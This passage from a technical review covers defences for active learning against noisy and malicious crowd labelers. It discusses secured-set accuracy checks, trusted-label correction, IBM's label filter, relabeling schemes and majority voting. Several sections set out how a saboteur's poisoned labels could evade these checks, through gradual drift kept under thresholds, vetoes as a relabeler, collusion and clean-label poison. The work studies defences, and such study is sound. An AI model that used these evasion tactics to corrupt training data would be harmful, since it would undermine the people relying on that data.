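|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2 | 10% | 87% | 26% |
| 500 | 1 | 18% | 98% | 3% |
| 500 | 2 | 3% | 50% | 18% |
| 500 | 3 | 0.3% | 6% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.5% | 9% | 10% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 3% |

With a fixed set, moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other. A larger set reduces both, but the required size grows quickly as the drop gets smaller. To detect a true drop of $\delta$, a project needs roughly

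$$n \approx \frac{d\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2}{\delta^2}$$

items, where $z_\alpha$ and $z_\beta$ are the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to the acceptable rates of false alarms and misses. For a 5 percent chance of any false alarm in 20 rounds and a 10 percent chance of a miss, a 3-point drop takes about 1,100 items and a 1-point drop about 10,000. A project that can afford only a thousand training labels won't buy ten thousand more to check them.

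Real training adds noise that this calculation leaves out. In *Robust (Deep) Learning Framework Against Dirty Labels and Beyond*, Ghiassi, Younesian and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on labels arriving in batches and tracked their accuracy on items with known labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, accuracy fell and recovered with each new batch even when all the labels were correct. This was partly because each batch was a slightly different sample, and partly because the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, returned to its high starting value at each batch. Their models trained only on data from the newest batch, so a project that retrains on all its labels should see smaller swings. It should still wait until training has finished before running the check, and averaging over several training runs would also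 help.

The check can also miss an attack while the model is improving, because it measures only the net effect of a batch. In an early round, honest labels might raise accuracy by 5 points while malicious ones lower it by 3. Accuracy on the secured set still rises by 2 points, so the batch passes. The check is therefore weakest when the model is improving fastest, which is also when bad labels have the most influence on later queries.

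### Which earlier model to compare with

An attacker who knows about the threshold can stay under it. Suppose each batch lowers true accuracy by half a point, so the model loses 10 points over 20 rounds. With 2,000 secured items and a 2-point threshold, comparing each model with the previous one would raise an alarm in about 0.3 percent of rounds, and the chance of any alarm in the 20 rounds would be only 6 percent. A larger secured set would make an alarm even less likely, because random error would less often make a half-point drop look like a 2-point one.

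Comparing each model with the best earlier one solves this problem because the small losses add up. The true gap reaches 2 points after four rounds and 3 points after six, when the same check would raise an alarm with about 97 percent probability. After an alarm in round six, though, it is harder to know where to look, because any of the six batches may be at fault.

The best earlier model's score is also partly luck. Suppose 20 models are equally accurate and every pair differs on 6 percent of 500 items. The highest of the 20 measured accuracies will be about 1.4 points too high on average. An equally accurate new model then has a 26 percent chance of scoring more than 2 points below that highest score, compared with 3 percent when the reference is the previous model. The project would have to raise the threshold to about 3 points to bring the chance back to 3 percent. It could instead use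 a fixed reference model, selected because experts had checked the labels it was trained on, and replace it only after another such check.

Either way, some earlier model has to be sound. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, note that a defender can detect poison by a drop in accuracy if the training data were clean at first and the poison came later. They regard the case with no guaranteed clean portion as harder. Active learning easily falls into the harder case, since the first batch may come from the same crowd as all the others. If a saboteur supplies one label in eleven from the start, his labels shift the decision boundary in the first model and every later one, so accuracy never drops from one round to the next. Leaving out one labeler at a time could still expose him, because it compares the current model with one trained without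 his labels and so measures the harm from all rounds in a single test.

### Using the trusted labels to correct the model

A project that owns a thousand trusted labels could also put them to work in training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks on Labels Corrupted by Severe Noise*, use them to estimate how the crowd as a whole mislabels each class. They first train a model on the untrusted labels, so that it learns to imitate the crowd, errors included. Then they run it on the trusted items. If $A_i$ is the set of trusted items whose true class is $i$, the estimated probability that the crowd labels such an item $j$ is the model's average prediction:

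$$\hat{C}_{ij} = \frac{1}{|A_i|} \sum_{x \in A_i} \hat{p}(\text{label } j \mid x).$$

Younesian and colleagues later estimated each labeler's confusion matrix in much the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues use the matrix to train a second model. During training, they multiply this model's predictions by the matrix before comparing them with the untrusted labels, but leave its predictions for trusted items unchanged.

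The correction helps against the saboteur who supplies one label in eleven and calls every airplane a frog. In a group of blurry images of which 52 percent are really airplanes, only 47 percent of the labels are "airplane", so an ordinary model learns to call these images frogs. With the correction, the model can predict 0.52, which the matrix converts to $0.52 \times 10/11 = 0.47$, matching the labels. This returns the decision threshold from 0.55 to 0.50 without requiring a sound earlier model. However, the saboteur can keep labeling, because the matrix describes the labelers as a group and can't identify individuals. The method also assumes that errors depend only on an item's class, so it would only partly correct for a saboteur who mislabels some kinds of airplane and not others.

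In one experiment on CIFAR-10, 5 percent of the 50,000 training labels were trusted, and labels in each class were randomly flipped to one particular wrong class. Averaged over flip rates from 0 to 100 percent, the error rate was roughly 53 percent without correction, 40 percent for a model trained on the trusted labels alone and 7 percent with the correction. When the corruption spread labels evenly over all the classes, the correction still cut the average error from about 32 to 9 percent. It helped much less with noisy labels drawn from a weak classifier, where error fell only from 28.3 to 26.9 percent with 1 percent of labels trusted.

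A method by Ren and colleagues, which Hendrycks and colleagues also tested, reached about 22 percent in the flipping experiment. It gives each training item a weight and uses the trusted items to adjust it. If $\ell_i$ is the model's loss (its measure of error) on training item $i$, $L$ its average loss on the trusted items, and $\eta$ the learning rate, then raising the weight $w_i$ changes the trusted loss after the next training step by approximately

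$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} \approx -\eta\, \nabla \ell_i \cdot \nabla L.$$

An item gains weight if training on it reduces the model's error on trusted items, and loses weight if training on it increases that error.

*Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhang, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how such weights change during training. It proves, under simplifying assumptions, that wrongly labeled items soon fall to a weight of zero and stay there until the model fits the trusted items well. After that, $\nabla L$ is too close to zero to distinguish wrongly labeled items, and they can regain weight. The paper's own method instead compares each item's internal features and label with those of 2,000 trusted items. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, with 40 percent of labels shifted to a related class, this method reached 73.2 percent accuracy, compared with 61.7 percent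 for the best rival and 42.7 percent for ordinary training. Most of the rivals use no trusted labels, so access to those labels probably explains part of the gap.

More recent work has tried to reduce the computation or trusted data that correction requires. *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) trains a label-correcting function alongside the classifier, using a small clean set to keep both from drifting. It reports better accuracy with less computation than earlier methods that learn from trusted data. *Step-E* (2025) treats the need for extra trusted data as a drawback and uses none, deciding only whether each training item should influence the model.

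That objection is especially strong here because correction and checking draw on the same trusted labels. Once trusted items have influenced training, accuracy on them is no longer an independent measure. A project with 2,000 trusted labels in ten classes might reasonably split them evenly between the two uses. That would leave 100 items per class for estimating the matrix and a secured set of 1,000 items. With a 2-point threshold, a check on that set would still catch a 3-point drop about nine times in ten.

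## Joining the two: a drop on the secured set triggers relabeling and score updates

Checking the model on the secured set can show that the newest batch of labels made it worse, but not which labels were wrong or who gave them. Trust scores can identify unreliable labelers, but computing them requires overlapping answers, which a project that buys one label per item doesn't have. Combining the two methods helps with both problems. The project buys single labels until performance drops on the secured set, then pays to have the suspect items relabeled and uses the new labels to update the labelers' scores.

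### IBM's filter and its two kinds of probe

IBM filed a patent on a design like this in 2017 and received it in 2021. In *Filter for harmful training samples in active learning systems*, Duesterwald, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe a service that collects training labels from its own users, any of whom may be hostile. They are particularly concerned with "boiling frog" attacks, in which small changes that each look harmless gradually add up to serious damage.

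The filter examines each label before the model trains on it. The service keeps several earlier versions of its model, called reference models, and runs each of them on the newly labeled item. If reference model $i$ predicts some class with confidence $c_i$, the risk of the new label is

$$R_i = \begin{cases} c_i & \text{if the prediction differs from the label},\\ -c_i & \text{if they match.} \end{cases}$$

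For instance, if a labeler answers "Blue" and the model predicts "Red" with confidence 0.9, the risk is 0.9. A prediction of "Blue" with the same confidence gives −0.9, and a prediction of "Red" with confidence 0.2 gives 0.2. In the simplest version, the overall risk is the highest $R_i$.

Taking the highest value is meant to catch slow attacks. Suppose a saboteur has gradually moved the decision boundary, so that the newest model mistakes an airplane for a frog with confidence 0.6, while the oldest still recognizes the airplane with confidence 0.8. If he labels the image "frog", the newest model gives a risk of −0.6 and the oldest gives 0.8, so the label looks dangerous even though it matches the newest model's prediction. The drawback is that an honest labeler who corrects a confident mistake by the oldest model also gets 0.8, and old models make many mistakes, which labels are bought to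 correct.

The filter is weakest on the items that uncertainty strategies pick. The current model has low confidence on these items, and if the older models do too, a false label on one of them may score only 0.2. That label would pass in one of the patent's examples, which accepts any score up to 0.50.

A fuller version takes the labeler's trust score $U$ into account, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$F(R,U) = (1-U)\bigl(\max_i R_i + 1\bigr) - 1.$$

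The patent suggests a trust score of 1 for an employee who runs the system and 0.2 for everyone else. If the highest $R_i$ is 0.9, a labeler with a score of 0.2 gets an overall risk of 0.52, and one with a score of 0.75 gets −0.53. This version would need a threshold well below 0.50. Since $R_i$ never exceeds 1, at a threshold of 0.50 the system would accept any label from anyone with a trust score of 0.25 or more.

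The service accepts low-risk labels and rejects high-risk ones. If the risk is in between, it can hold the label and send out two kinds of probes.

A vertical probe tests the same labeler on more items whose labels the service already knows or the model predicts with high confidence. It works like a gold question, except that the service can choose items similar to the suspicious one. If Dan, who calls every airplane a frog, has just labeled an airplane, three more airplanes will expose him. With ten classes, three items drawn at random would include an airplane only 27 percent of the time.

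A horizontal probe sends the suspicious item itself to other labelers. The service asks more people when the item or the labeler is more suspicious, and it sets a minimum level of agreement. If the labelers disagree, the service can adjust the trust scores of everyone involved and give more weight to those who already have high scores. It can also replace an old label if the new labeler's score is much higher than the original labeler's.

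Duesterwald and colleagues list several policies for choosing between horizontal and vertical probes. Under one, the service favors horizontal probes while it has few known answers, then shifts to a hybrid in which each person asked for a second opinion also gets a vertical probe. They criticize plain agreement between labelers because a coordinated group can form the majority. Their horizontal probes have the same weakness, and the hybrid policy is probably their best protection against it.

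Trust can also rise too easily in this design. In the patent's example, a labeler called Ben answers three vertical probes correctly, and his score rises from 0.95 to 1.0. In the formula above, a score of 1.0 gives every label he supplies a risk of −1, whatever the reference models predict. After that, only routine probes could catch him mislabeling. The patent provides for these, for example after every $n$ labels, and for scores that change with time and use. The patent reports no experiments, so there is no evidence of how well this works.

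### The method of Lin, Luley and Xiong

Lin and colleagues look for harm in the retrained model instead of for contradictions in single labels. Their method runs as follows.

1. The project trains a first model on $m$ randomly drawn items and sets aside a representative secured set.
2. It groups the unlabeled items into clusters with a standard algorithm such as k-means. From each cluster it picks the items that are least like anything already labeled, meaning those whose nearest labeled neighbor is farthest away, measured by the items' features.
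3. Labelers label the chosen items.
4. The project makes artificial examples from the labeled images, either by adding random noise or by altering an image just enough for the model to misclassify it. Each altered image keeps the label of the original, so it uses none of the labeling budget.
5. The project retrains on everything collected so far, which gives model $F_i$.
6. It compares the accuracy of $F_i$ on the secured set with that of the previous model, $F_{i-1}$. If accuracy has not fallen by the tolerance threshold $\epsilon$, the project accepts $F_i$ and either stops or returns to step 2.
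7. If accuracy has fallen that far, three independent labelers relabel every item in the newest batch.
8. If the three give different answers for an item, the project discards it.
9. If all three agree with one another and contradict the original labeler, the project lowers that labeler's trust score.

The project also refreshes the secured set every $q$ rounds so it continues to represent the data. If the data do not change and the set stays secure, $q$ can be infinite. After a refresh, the project should test $F_{i-1}$ again on the new set, because the old accuracy figure came from different items.

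Steps 2 and 4 can increase the harm from a false label. Step 2 steers later queries away from items near the mislabeled one, a problem that Shafir and colleagues also found in strategies that look for typical items. Step 4 copies the false label onto several altered versions of the image, which the project also has to delete if it later discards the original.

Relabeling does not remove clean-label poison, because three honest people will all confirm the original label.

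### What the unanimity rule costs

Lin and colleagues chose three relabelers by calculating the chance that at least one is right. If each is right with probability $P_1$ and they err independently, the chance for $h$ relabelers is

$$P_h = 1 - (1 - P_1)^h.$$

They took $P_1$ from a CIFAR-10 experiment in Ho-Phuoc's *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2018). Sixty students sorted the 10,000 test images into the ten classes, with six students per image, and were right 93.91 percent of the time on average. With $P_1$ at 93.91 percent, two relabelers give 99.63 percent and three give 99.98 percent, which is above the 99.95 percent that Lin and colleagues suggest as a target.

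But step 8 keeps an item only if all three relabelers give the same answer. All three are right with probability $0.9391^3$, or 83 percent. With two classes, all three give the same wrong answer 0.02 percent of the time. In the remaining 17 percent of cases they disagree, and the project discards the item. After a false alarm, the project pays for three more labels per item and loses about a sixth of a harmless batch.

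Ho-Phuoc's results also show that the students' errors were not independent. All six students were right on 7,929 images, exactly five on 1,247 and exactly four on 398, while all six were wrong on 29. If three of the six are drawn at random for each image, all three are right on 86.4 percent of images, and at least one is right on 99.0 percent. Assuming independence slightly overstates the share of items lost to disagreement and understates the chance that all three are wrong by a factor of about forty.

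The students' errors were concentrated on the same hard images, so the discards would be too. They would all come from the 2,071 images that at least one student got wrong, and would remove more than 60 percent of them. The neural networks that Ho-Phuoc tested also did worse on images that people found hard. Losing these images would be bad because a model probably has a lot to learn from them.

A paid crowd can disagree much more. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) had three Mechanical Turk workers label each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. About 18 percent of the labels were wrong, and all three workers agreed on only 60.27 percent of the images, so the unanimity rule would have discarded the other roughly 40 percent.

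The remaining labels would have been very accurate, though. The reported figures imply that all three workers gave the same wrong answer on about 0.5 percent of the images, or 0.8 percent of those the rule would have kept. A majority vote, with three-way ties settled at random, kept every image but mislabeled 9.03 percent.

These averages cover ten classes, and some pairs are much easier to tell apart than others. The workers often confused trucks with automobiles and one animal with another. People seldom mistake an airplane for a frog, so in a project with only those two classes, the loss from honest disagreement should be well below 17 percent.

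### What a dishonest relabeler can do

Under the unanimity rule, a single relabeler can get an item discarded by giving a false answer. Suppose one person in a crowd of eleven is a saboteur, and the project draws three relabelers at random from the ten people who did not label the item originally. The saboteur will be among them for 30 percent of the honest labelers' items. His false answers won't lower his own score, because step 9 lowers only the original labeler's score.

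A majority vote would remove the saboteur's veto, but his false answer would win whenever at least one of the two honest relabelers made the same mistake, which happens about 12 percent of the time in a two-class task. Requiring unanimity makes it very hard for him to insert false labels, though he can still get good items removed. This tradeoff is reasonable if unlabeled items are plentiful and there is only one saboteur.

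Two saboteurs can protect each other. If one labels an airplane as a frog, there is a 30 percent chance that the other is among the three relabelers. If the second repeats the false label, an item that might have counted against the first is discarded as an ordinary disagreement, and no one's score changes. Framing an honest labeler is harder because it usually takes three dishonest relabelers. The chance that saboteurs fill all three places is 1 in 120 if there are three among the eleven labelers, and 1 in 6 if there are six.

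IBM's patent already contained a partial remedy. Its horizontal probes can change the scores of everyone in a disagreement, so a person who keeps vetoing good items would lose trust. Under its hybrid policy, the service also tests the people whose second opinions it is about to use.

### How far the original labeler's score falls

Lin and colleagues do not give a starting score, a score at which the project excludes a labeler, a value for the threshold $\epsilon$ or a size for the secured set. The rule never raises a score and lowers one only after an alarm, so a saboteur who keeps the damage below the threshold keeps his score. A saboteur who lies only in the first batch also keeps his score, because there is no earlier model to compare the first model with.

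The size of each reduction depends on the retrained model $F_i$. If $F_i$ misclassifies the item with low confidence, Lin and colleagues reason that this may be a mild drift, and they reduce the score by an amount inversely proportional to the model's confidence. If it misclassifies the item with high confidence, they say the project should check whether the labeler is trustworthy, but they do not say where high confidence begins or what the check consists of.

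Making the reduction inversely proportional to the model's confidence seems backwards, because a less confident misclassification is supposed to be a milder case but leads to a larger reduction. With two classes the effect is limited, since a model's confidence in its prediction is always between 0.5 and 1, so the largest reduction is at most twice the smallest.

A more serious problem is that $F_i$ has been trained on the label in question. A large neural network can memorize single training labels, so one honest slip may make it misclassify an item with high confidence. If the other labels outweigh a lie and $F_i$ classifies the item correctly, the rule does not specify a reduction, because there is no misclassification to base it on. The previous model, $F_{i-1}$, would be a better check because it was not trained on the new batch. IBM's reference models have the same advantage.

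### One round worked through

The figures in this example are illustrative, apart from the 93.91 percent labeling accuracy. Eleven people label 30 new images each, for a total of 330, half of them airplanes and half frogs. Dan calls every airplane a frog and labels frogs correctly. The other ten are each right 93.91 percent of the time and err independently. The secured set has 1,000 items, and the threshold for relabeling is a drop in accuracy of 2 percentage points. After retraining, the model's accuracy on the secured set falls from 88 to 85 percent, so the project has three other people relabel each image, which adds 990 labels. The table shows the expected results, rounded to whole images.

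| Images | Number | Kept | Discarded | Original labeler contradicted by all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplanes labeled by Dan | 15 | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| Frogs labeled by Dan | 15 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Airplanes labeled by others | 150 | 87 | 63 | 5 |
| Frogs labeled by others | 150 | 127 | 23 | 8 |

All 15 of Dan's false labels are likely to be removed. The relabelers unanimously contradict him on 12 of the images, which presumably take the new label, and the project discards the other three. The same process removes nearly all of the honest labelers' mistakes.

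However, the batch began with 165 images of each class and now has 99 airplanes and 139 frogs. Dan caused most of this imbalance as a relabeler. He was on the panel for 45 of the airplanes that other people had labeled, and he vetoed nearly all of them. His relabeling therefore partly achieved what his original labels were meant to achieve.

Suppose everyone's score starts at 1.0, the project excludes anyone below 0.7, and each contradicted label lowers the labeler's score by 0.02 divided by the confidence of $F_i$. If that confidence is 0.6 each time, each reduction is about 0.033. Dan loses 0.40 over his 12 contradicted labels and falls to 0.60, so the project excludes him. The other ten people have 13 contradicted labels between them and end up at 0.96 on average.

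Suppose Dan's attack had worked better, and $F_i$ classified his 12 airplanes as frogs with confidence 0.95. The same formula would lower his score by only 0.25, to 0.75, and he would stay. Lin and colleagues call for a check of the labeler in this situation, so the outcome would depend on what the project's staff decided.

Repeated alarms would also lower the honest labelers' scores. At 0.6 confidence, each alarm like this one lowers them by about 0.043 on average, so after seven alarms the average honest labeler's score would be just below 0.7. Of two equally accurate labelers, the one who answers more questions would reach that level sooner. The Beta score described earlier avoids this because it counts right answers as well as wrong ones. If the project scored each person by the share of their relabeled items on which all three relabelers contradicted them, Dan would be at 40 percent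 after this round and the others at about 4 percent. The honest labelers would stay near 4 percent however many alarms there were.

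## Paying for repeated labels instead of judging labelers

A team needs to score labelers only if it wants to know who is at fault. To get correct labels, it can ask several people about each item and use the majority answer. It then doesn't need gold questions or a rule for excluding people, and it can't dismiss an honest labeler over a few chance mistakes.

A majority vote can limit the damage from a saboteur whom nobody has identified. Suppose Dan, who calls every airplane a frog, works in a crowd of eleven, and the other ten are each right 90 percent of the time. With one label per image, 18 percent of the airplanes are labeled as frogs. Buying three labels per image from different people and taking the majority vote reduces this to 7 percent. Dan is one of the three labelers for 27 percent of the airplanes, and he wins those votes only if at least one of the two honest labelers makes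 a mistake, which happens 19 percent of the time. If the honest labelers never made mistakes, he would lose every vote, and the shift in the decision boundary calculated earlier would disappear.

### When a vote helps and when it hurts

With two classes and three labelers who are each right with probability $p$ and err independently, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

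$$q = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

At 90 percent accuracy, the vote is wrong $1 - (2.43 - 1.458) = 2.8$ percent of the time. The table gives the error for other accuracies and larger panels.

| Accuracy of each labeler | One label | Three | Five | Eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| 70% | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 7.8% |
| 45% | 55% | 57.5% | 59.3% | 63.3% |

When labelers are right less than 50 percent of the time, every extra label makes the result worse. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis call this the adversarial setting in *Get Another Label?* (2008), the paper that began the systematic study of when repeated labels improve a trained model.

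They also considered labelers of unequal skill. If one labeler is right 90 percent of the time, another 70 and a third 45, their majority vote is right 78 percent of the time, so the project would do better to ask only the best one. If the three accuracies are evenly spaced around 70 percent, the majority vote beats the best labeler only when the spacing is less than about 9 points. The advantage of asking the best labeler alone is the main argument for scoring people, but it only helps a project that can find out who that labeler is.

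The 50 percent threshold applies to two classes. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) proves that with $L$ classes and evenly scattered errors, voting succeeds in the long run if average accuracy is above $1/L$. With ten classes, three labelers who are each right 45 percent of the time get the correct label about 55 percent of the time, if the project settles three-way ties at random. Extra classes give less protection against malicious mislabeling, which puts all the wrong votes on one class instead of spreading them across nine as honest mistakes do.

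Even when a vote improves labels, spending the money on labeling new items might improve the model more. Sheng and colleagues simulated this choice on a dataset for classifying mushrooms, assuming that unlabeled items cost nothing. With labelers who were right 60 percent of the time and 100 items already labeled, buying more labels for those items produced the better model. With labelers who were right 80 percent of the time and only 50 items already labeled, labeling new items was better, because the existing labels were already fairly good and a model trained on few items gains a lot from each new one.

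### Choosing between a new item and a second label

Giving every item the same number of labels wastes money on the easy ones. But Sheng and colleagues found that relabeling the items on which people disagree most eventually did worse than spreading the labels evenly, because it meant buying more and more labels for a few items with mixed answers. If labelers are right 60 percent of the time, an item with 600 votes for one class and 400 for the other looks disputed, although its class is practically certain. An item with three matching wrong answers looks settled, so it got no more labels.

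After $a$ votes for one class and $b$ for the other, their own measure is the probability that a Beta$(a+1,\,b+1)$ variable lies on the minority's side of one half. This is 31 percent for a vote of two to one, 6 percent for three to none, and almost zero for 600 to 400. They combined this measure with the model's uncertainty about the item. Over twelve datasets with simulated labelers at 60 percent accuracy, the combination gave an average model accuracy of 79.5 percent, compared with 73.7 percent for spreading labels evenly.

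Goh and Mueller (2023), in *ActiveLab*, extend the choice to items that nobody has labeled yet. Their method gives every item a score and buys one more label for each of the lowest-scoring items. For an item that already has labels, the score estimates how likely the current consensus label $\hat y$ is to be right:

$$s = \frac{w_M\, p_M(\hat y) + \bar w \cdot \frac{1}{K} + \sum_j w_j\, p_j(\hat y)}{w_M + \bar w + \sum_j w_j}.$$

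Here $p_M(\hat y)$ is the model's probability for the consensus label, $K$ is the number of classes, and the sums run over the people who labeled the item. If labeler $j$ chose $\hat y$, $p_j(\hat y)$ is $P$, the rate at which a typical labeler agrees with the consensus. Otherwise it is $(1-P)/(K-1)$. The weights $w_M$ and $w_j$ reflect how reliable the model and each labeler seem, and $\bar w$ is the average labeler's weight. The $1/K$ term lowers the score when an item has few labels. For an unlabeled item, the method drops the sums over labelers and uses the model's top class as $\hat y$.

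The scores below are for an invented two-class example with $P = 0.8$, where the model has a weight of 1 and each labeler has a weight of 0.5.

| Image | Model's prediction | Existing label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | airplane, 0.55 | none | 0.533 |
| B | airplane, 0.90 | frog | 0.625 |
| C | airplane, 0.90 | none | 0.767 |
| D | airplane, 0.90 | airplane | 0.775 |

The method would first get a label for A, where the model's prediction is uncertain, and then a second label for B, where the model's prediction is confident but differs from the labeler's answer. It would turn to C and D last.

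If Dan supplied the label on B, this is the right response. But if his earlier labels have trained the model to classify such airplanes as frogs with 0.90 confidence, its prediction matches his label and the image scores 0.775. ActiveLab takes each prediction from a copy of the model that was not trained on that image, so a false label can't influence the prediction used to check it, but Dan's other false labels can.

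ActiveLab still judges labelers to some extent, because the weight $w_j$ depends on how often labeler $j$ agrees with others. A low weight reduces a labeler's influence without excluding them. Each labeler has a single weight for all classes, so, like overall accuracy, it might not reveal an attack on one class.

Goh and Mueller compared ActiveLab with entropy selection that only labeled new items, using robot navigation data and simulated labelers with various error rates. Allowing second labels gave equal or better accuracy at every error rate, and it appeared vital once more than 20 percent of labels were wrong. The 20 percent figure comes from one dataset with randomly placed errors. ActiveLab also did better than the other methods on CIFAR-10 images with labels from real people.

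### A test with hired labelers

Totakura and colleagues ran the fullest comparison on human answers. They hired people through Upwork, a freelancing platform, to label 3,000 texts from each of three collections: news articles in four classes, consumer complaints about financial products in six, and Wikipedia movie plots in four genres. Ten people labeled each of the first two sets and nine labeled the third, for 120 dollars per set. Average accuracy was 74 percent on the news, 79 on the complaints and 57 on the plots, with standard deviations across labelers of 20, 10 and 24 points. Labelers could decline to label a text, and did so 3 to 8 percent of the time.

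The researchers then replayed these answers to eight active learning methods. Each method first trained a BERT language model on 500 correctly labeled texts and had 100 units to spend in each of ten rounds. A label cost 1 to 10 units, and labels from more accurate labelers cost more.

Four of the methods picked a labeler at random: random selection, entropy, Coreset (which selects representative items) and BADGE (which selects uncertain and varied ones). CEAL and ImpOr chose the single best labeler for each item. ActiveLab and a method called Incremental could request several labels for the same item. The table gives the average number of texts queried per round, with the number correctly labeled in parentheses.

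| Method | News | Complaints | Movie plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18.7 (13.3) | 18.8 (13.5) | 20.1 (11.4) |
| Entropy | 18.2 (12.1) | 19.2 (12.9) | 20.3 (10.1) |
| Coreset | 18.3 (13.7) | 18.3 (12.8) | 20.5 (11.1) |
| BADGE | 18.6 (13.2) | 19.3 (14.0) | 20.5 (11.7) |
| CEAL | 16.4 (7.7) | 10.1 (8.2) | 17.0 (14.0) |
| ImpOr | 10.1 (2.9) | 14.2 (4.5) | 27.6 (13.0) |
| ActiveLab | 18.4 (6.6) | 19.0 (8.0) | 23.3 (10.2) |
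| Incremental | 4.3 (3.3) | 4.2 (3.1) | 4.1 (3.0) |

No method did best on every dataset. On the news articles, ActiveLab, Incremental and ImpOr did best, with no significant difference between them. ActiveLab significantly beat Incremental and ImpOr on the complaints. Incremental did best on the movie plots, where ImpOr came last.

Totakura and colleagues conclude that relabeling tends to work better than looking for the single best labeler. Of the twelve significance tests that directly compare a relabeling method with a single-labeler method, six were significant at the 5 percent level, and all six favored relabeling. This is decent support for a tendency, although each result averages only three runs.

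It is less clear why relabeling won. Totakura and colleagues suggest that a small clean batch can help a model more than a large dirty one. They point to the movie plots, where Incremental added about three correct labels and one wrong one per round, while ImpOr added thirteen correct and more than fourteen wrong. But CEAL added fourteen correct labels and three wrong ones on the same data. Its batches were larger than Incremental's and had a smaller share of wrong labels, yet its model was still significantly worse. Something other than label counts must matter, perhaps which texts each method chose.

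The news results are weak evidence about label quality because accuracy hardly changed over the ten rounds. Presumably the model had already learned most of what it could from the 500 correct starting labels. This may explain why ImpOr tied for the lead with fewer than three correct labels in ten.

Labeler quality affected every method. When the researchers used only the three least accurate people on the news articles, all eight methods deteriorated quickly. With only the three most accurate, CEAL improved a good deal, but ActiveLab got slightly worse because those people's labels were expensive.

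Incremental could label only about four texts a round because it paid for several answers to each. In *Robust Assignment of Labels for Active Learning with Sparse and Noisy Annotations*, Kałuża, Janusz and Ślęzak (2023) try to get the extra answers without paying for them. They train a model on each labeler's answers, use it to predict how that person would label the other items, and treat these models as additional voters whose reliability is estimated separately. In their simulations, fifteen labelers each answered about one item in 21, so roughly half the items had no label and only about 16 percent had two or more. They report better labels than majority voting on four public datasets. The method would give Dan a vote on every airplane in the pool, including those he has never seen, so it depends on estimating his reliability correctly.

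### Items that everyone gets wrong

The voting formula assumes that labelers err independently, but the Upwork labelers' errors were far from independent. All the labelers were wrong on 89 of the 3,000 news articles, 36 of the complaints and 16 of the movie plots. If people with the same average accuracies had erred independently, the expected numbers would have been at most 0.004, 0.0006 and 1.7, leaving aside the texts they declined to label. A vote can't correct the 89 articles, however many of these ten people the project asks.

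More voters help much less when they share mistakes. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group is worth, judged by how much its vote share varies. If the correctness of any two of $n$ voters has correlation $\gamma$, the group is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\gamma}$$

independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten.

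One of the 89 articles reports that currency traders were pessimistic about the dollar. Nine people filed it under business and one under sports, but the official class was world news. Most readers would probably choose business too. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) observes that methods for imperfect labelers generally assume one true label per item and treat any variation as noise. If the project used this article as a gold question, that assumption would penalize nine people for a sensible answer. The three-labeler rule of Lin and colleagues would usually accept "business" without dispute. Totakura and colleagues suggest letting labelers name a second choice, which might have revealed the overlap between business and world news.

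### Asking the same person again

For projects with only one suitable expert, *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (Al Forhad and Shi, 2026) proposes spending 20 percent of the budget on asking that expert for repeat labels.

To show why wrong labels need to be dealt with, Al Forhad and Shi first compared active learning with random selection. In their experiments, active learning did better when the labels were correct but worse when a moderate share were wrong. Uy found no such reversal on average, perhaps because Uy used a simpler model and began with correct labels, while Al Forhad and Shi trained deep networks and put errors in the first batch too.

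Their method looks for labels on items near the decision boundary and for labels that don't fit those of similar items, gradually giving more weight to the poor fit. With 30 percent of labels wrong, it reached 95 percent accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 88 percent for relabeling items at random. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 47 and 43 percent. The method also beat spending the whole budget on new items. A program simulated all the labeling by flipping correct labels at random.

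Good selection is essential here. Suppose the labeler errs with probability $\alpha$ each time and the new answer replaces the old one. Relabeling corrects a wrong label with probability $1-\alpha$ and spoils a right one with probability $\alpha$. If a share $h$ of the chosen labels is wrong, the gain is

$$h(1-\alpha) - (1-h)\alpha = h - \alpha,$$

so relabeling helps only if the method picks items that are wrong more often than average. Al Forhad and Shi report some improvement even from relabeling at random, which is hard to explain on these assumptions.

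The larger problem is that a second answer from the same person may not be new evidence. Al Forhad and Shi assume that errors are rare and independent, and model $k$ wrong answers on one item with the Poisson formula $e^{-\alpha}\alpha^k/k!$. For $\alpha = 0.3$ and $k = 3$, this gives 0.003. That is too low even if errors are independent, because the chance of three wrong answers in a row is then $0.3^3$, or 0.027. If the person repeats every mistake, the chance that all the answers are wrong stays at 0.30 however often the project asks. When Dan labels an airplane, the chance is 1 because he always gets airplanes wrong.

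They argue that one labeler can stand in for a pool, because the pool's average error rate can equal one person's. But even when the rates are equal, one person's errors can be less independent than a pool's. Someone who takes a badly written 7 for a 1 will probably do so again next week, while a colleague may not. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) offers some evidence that people repeat their answers. Its labelers rated how similar pairs of texts were, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay and in reverse order, and their ratings were highly stable. Class labels are probably not much less stable than these ratings.

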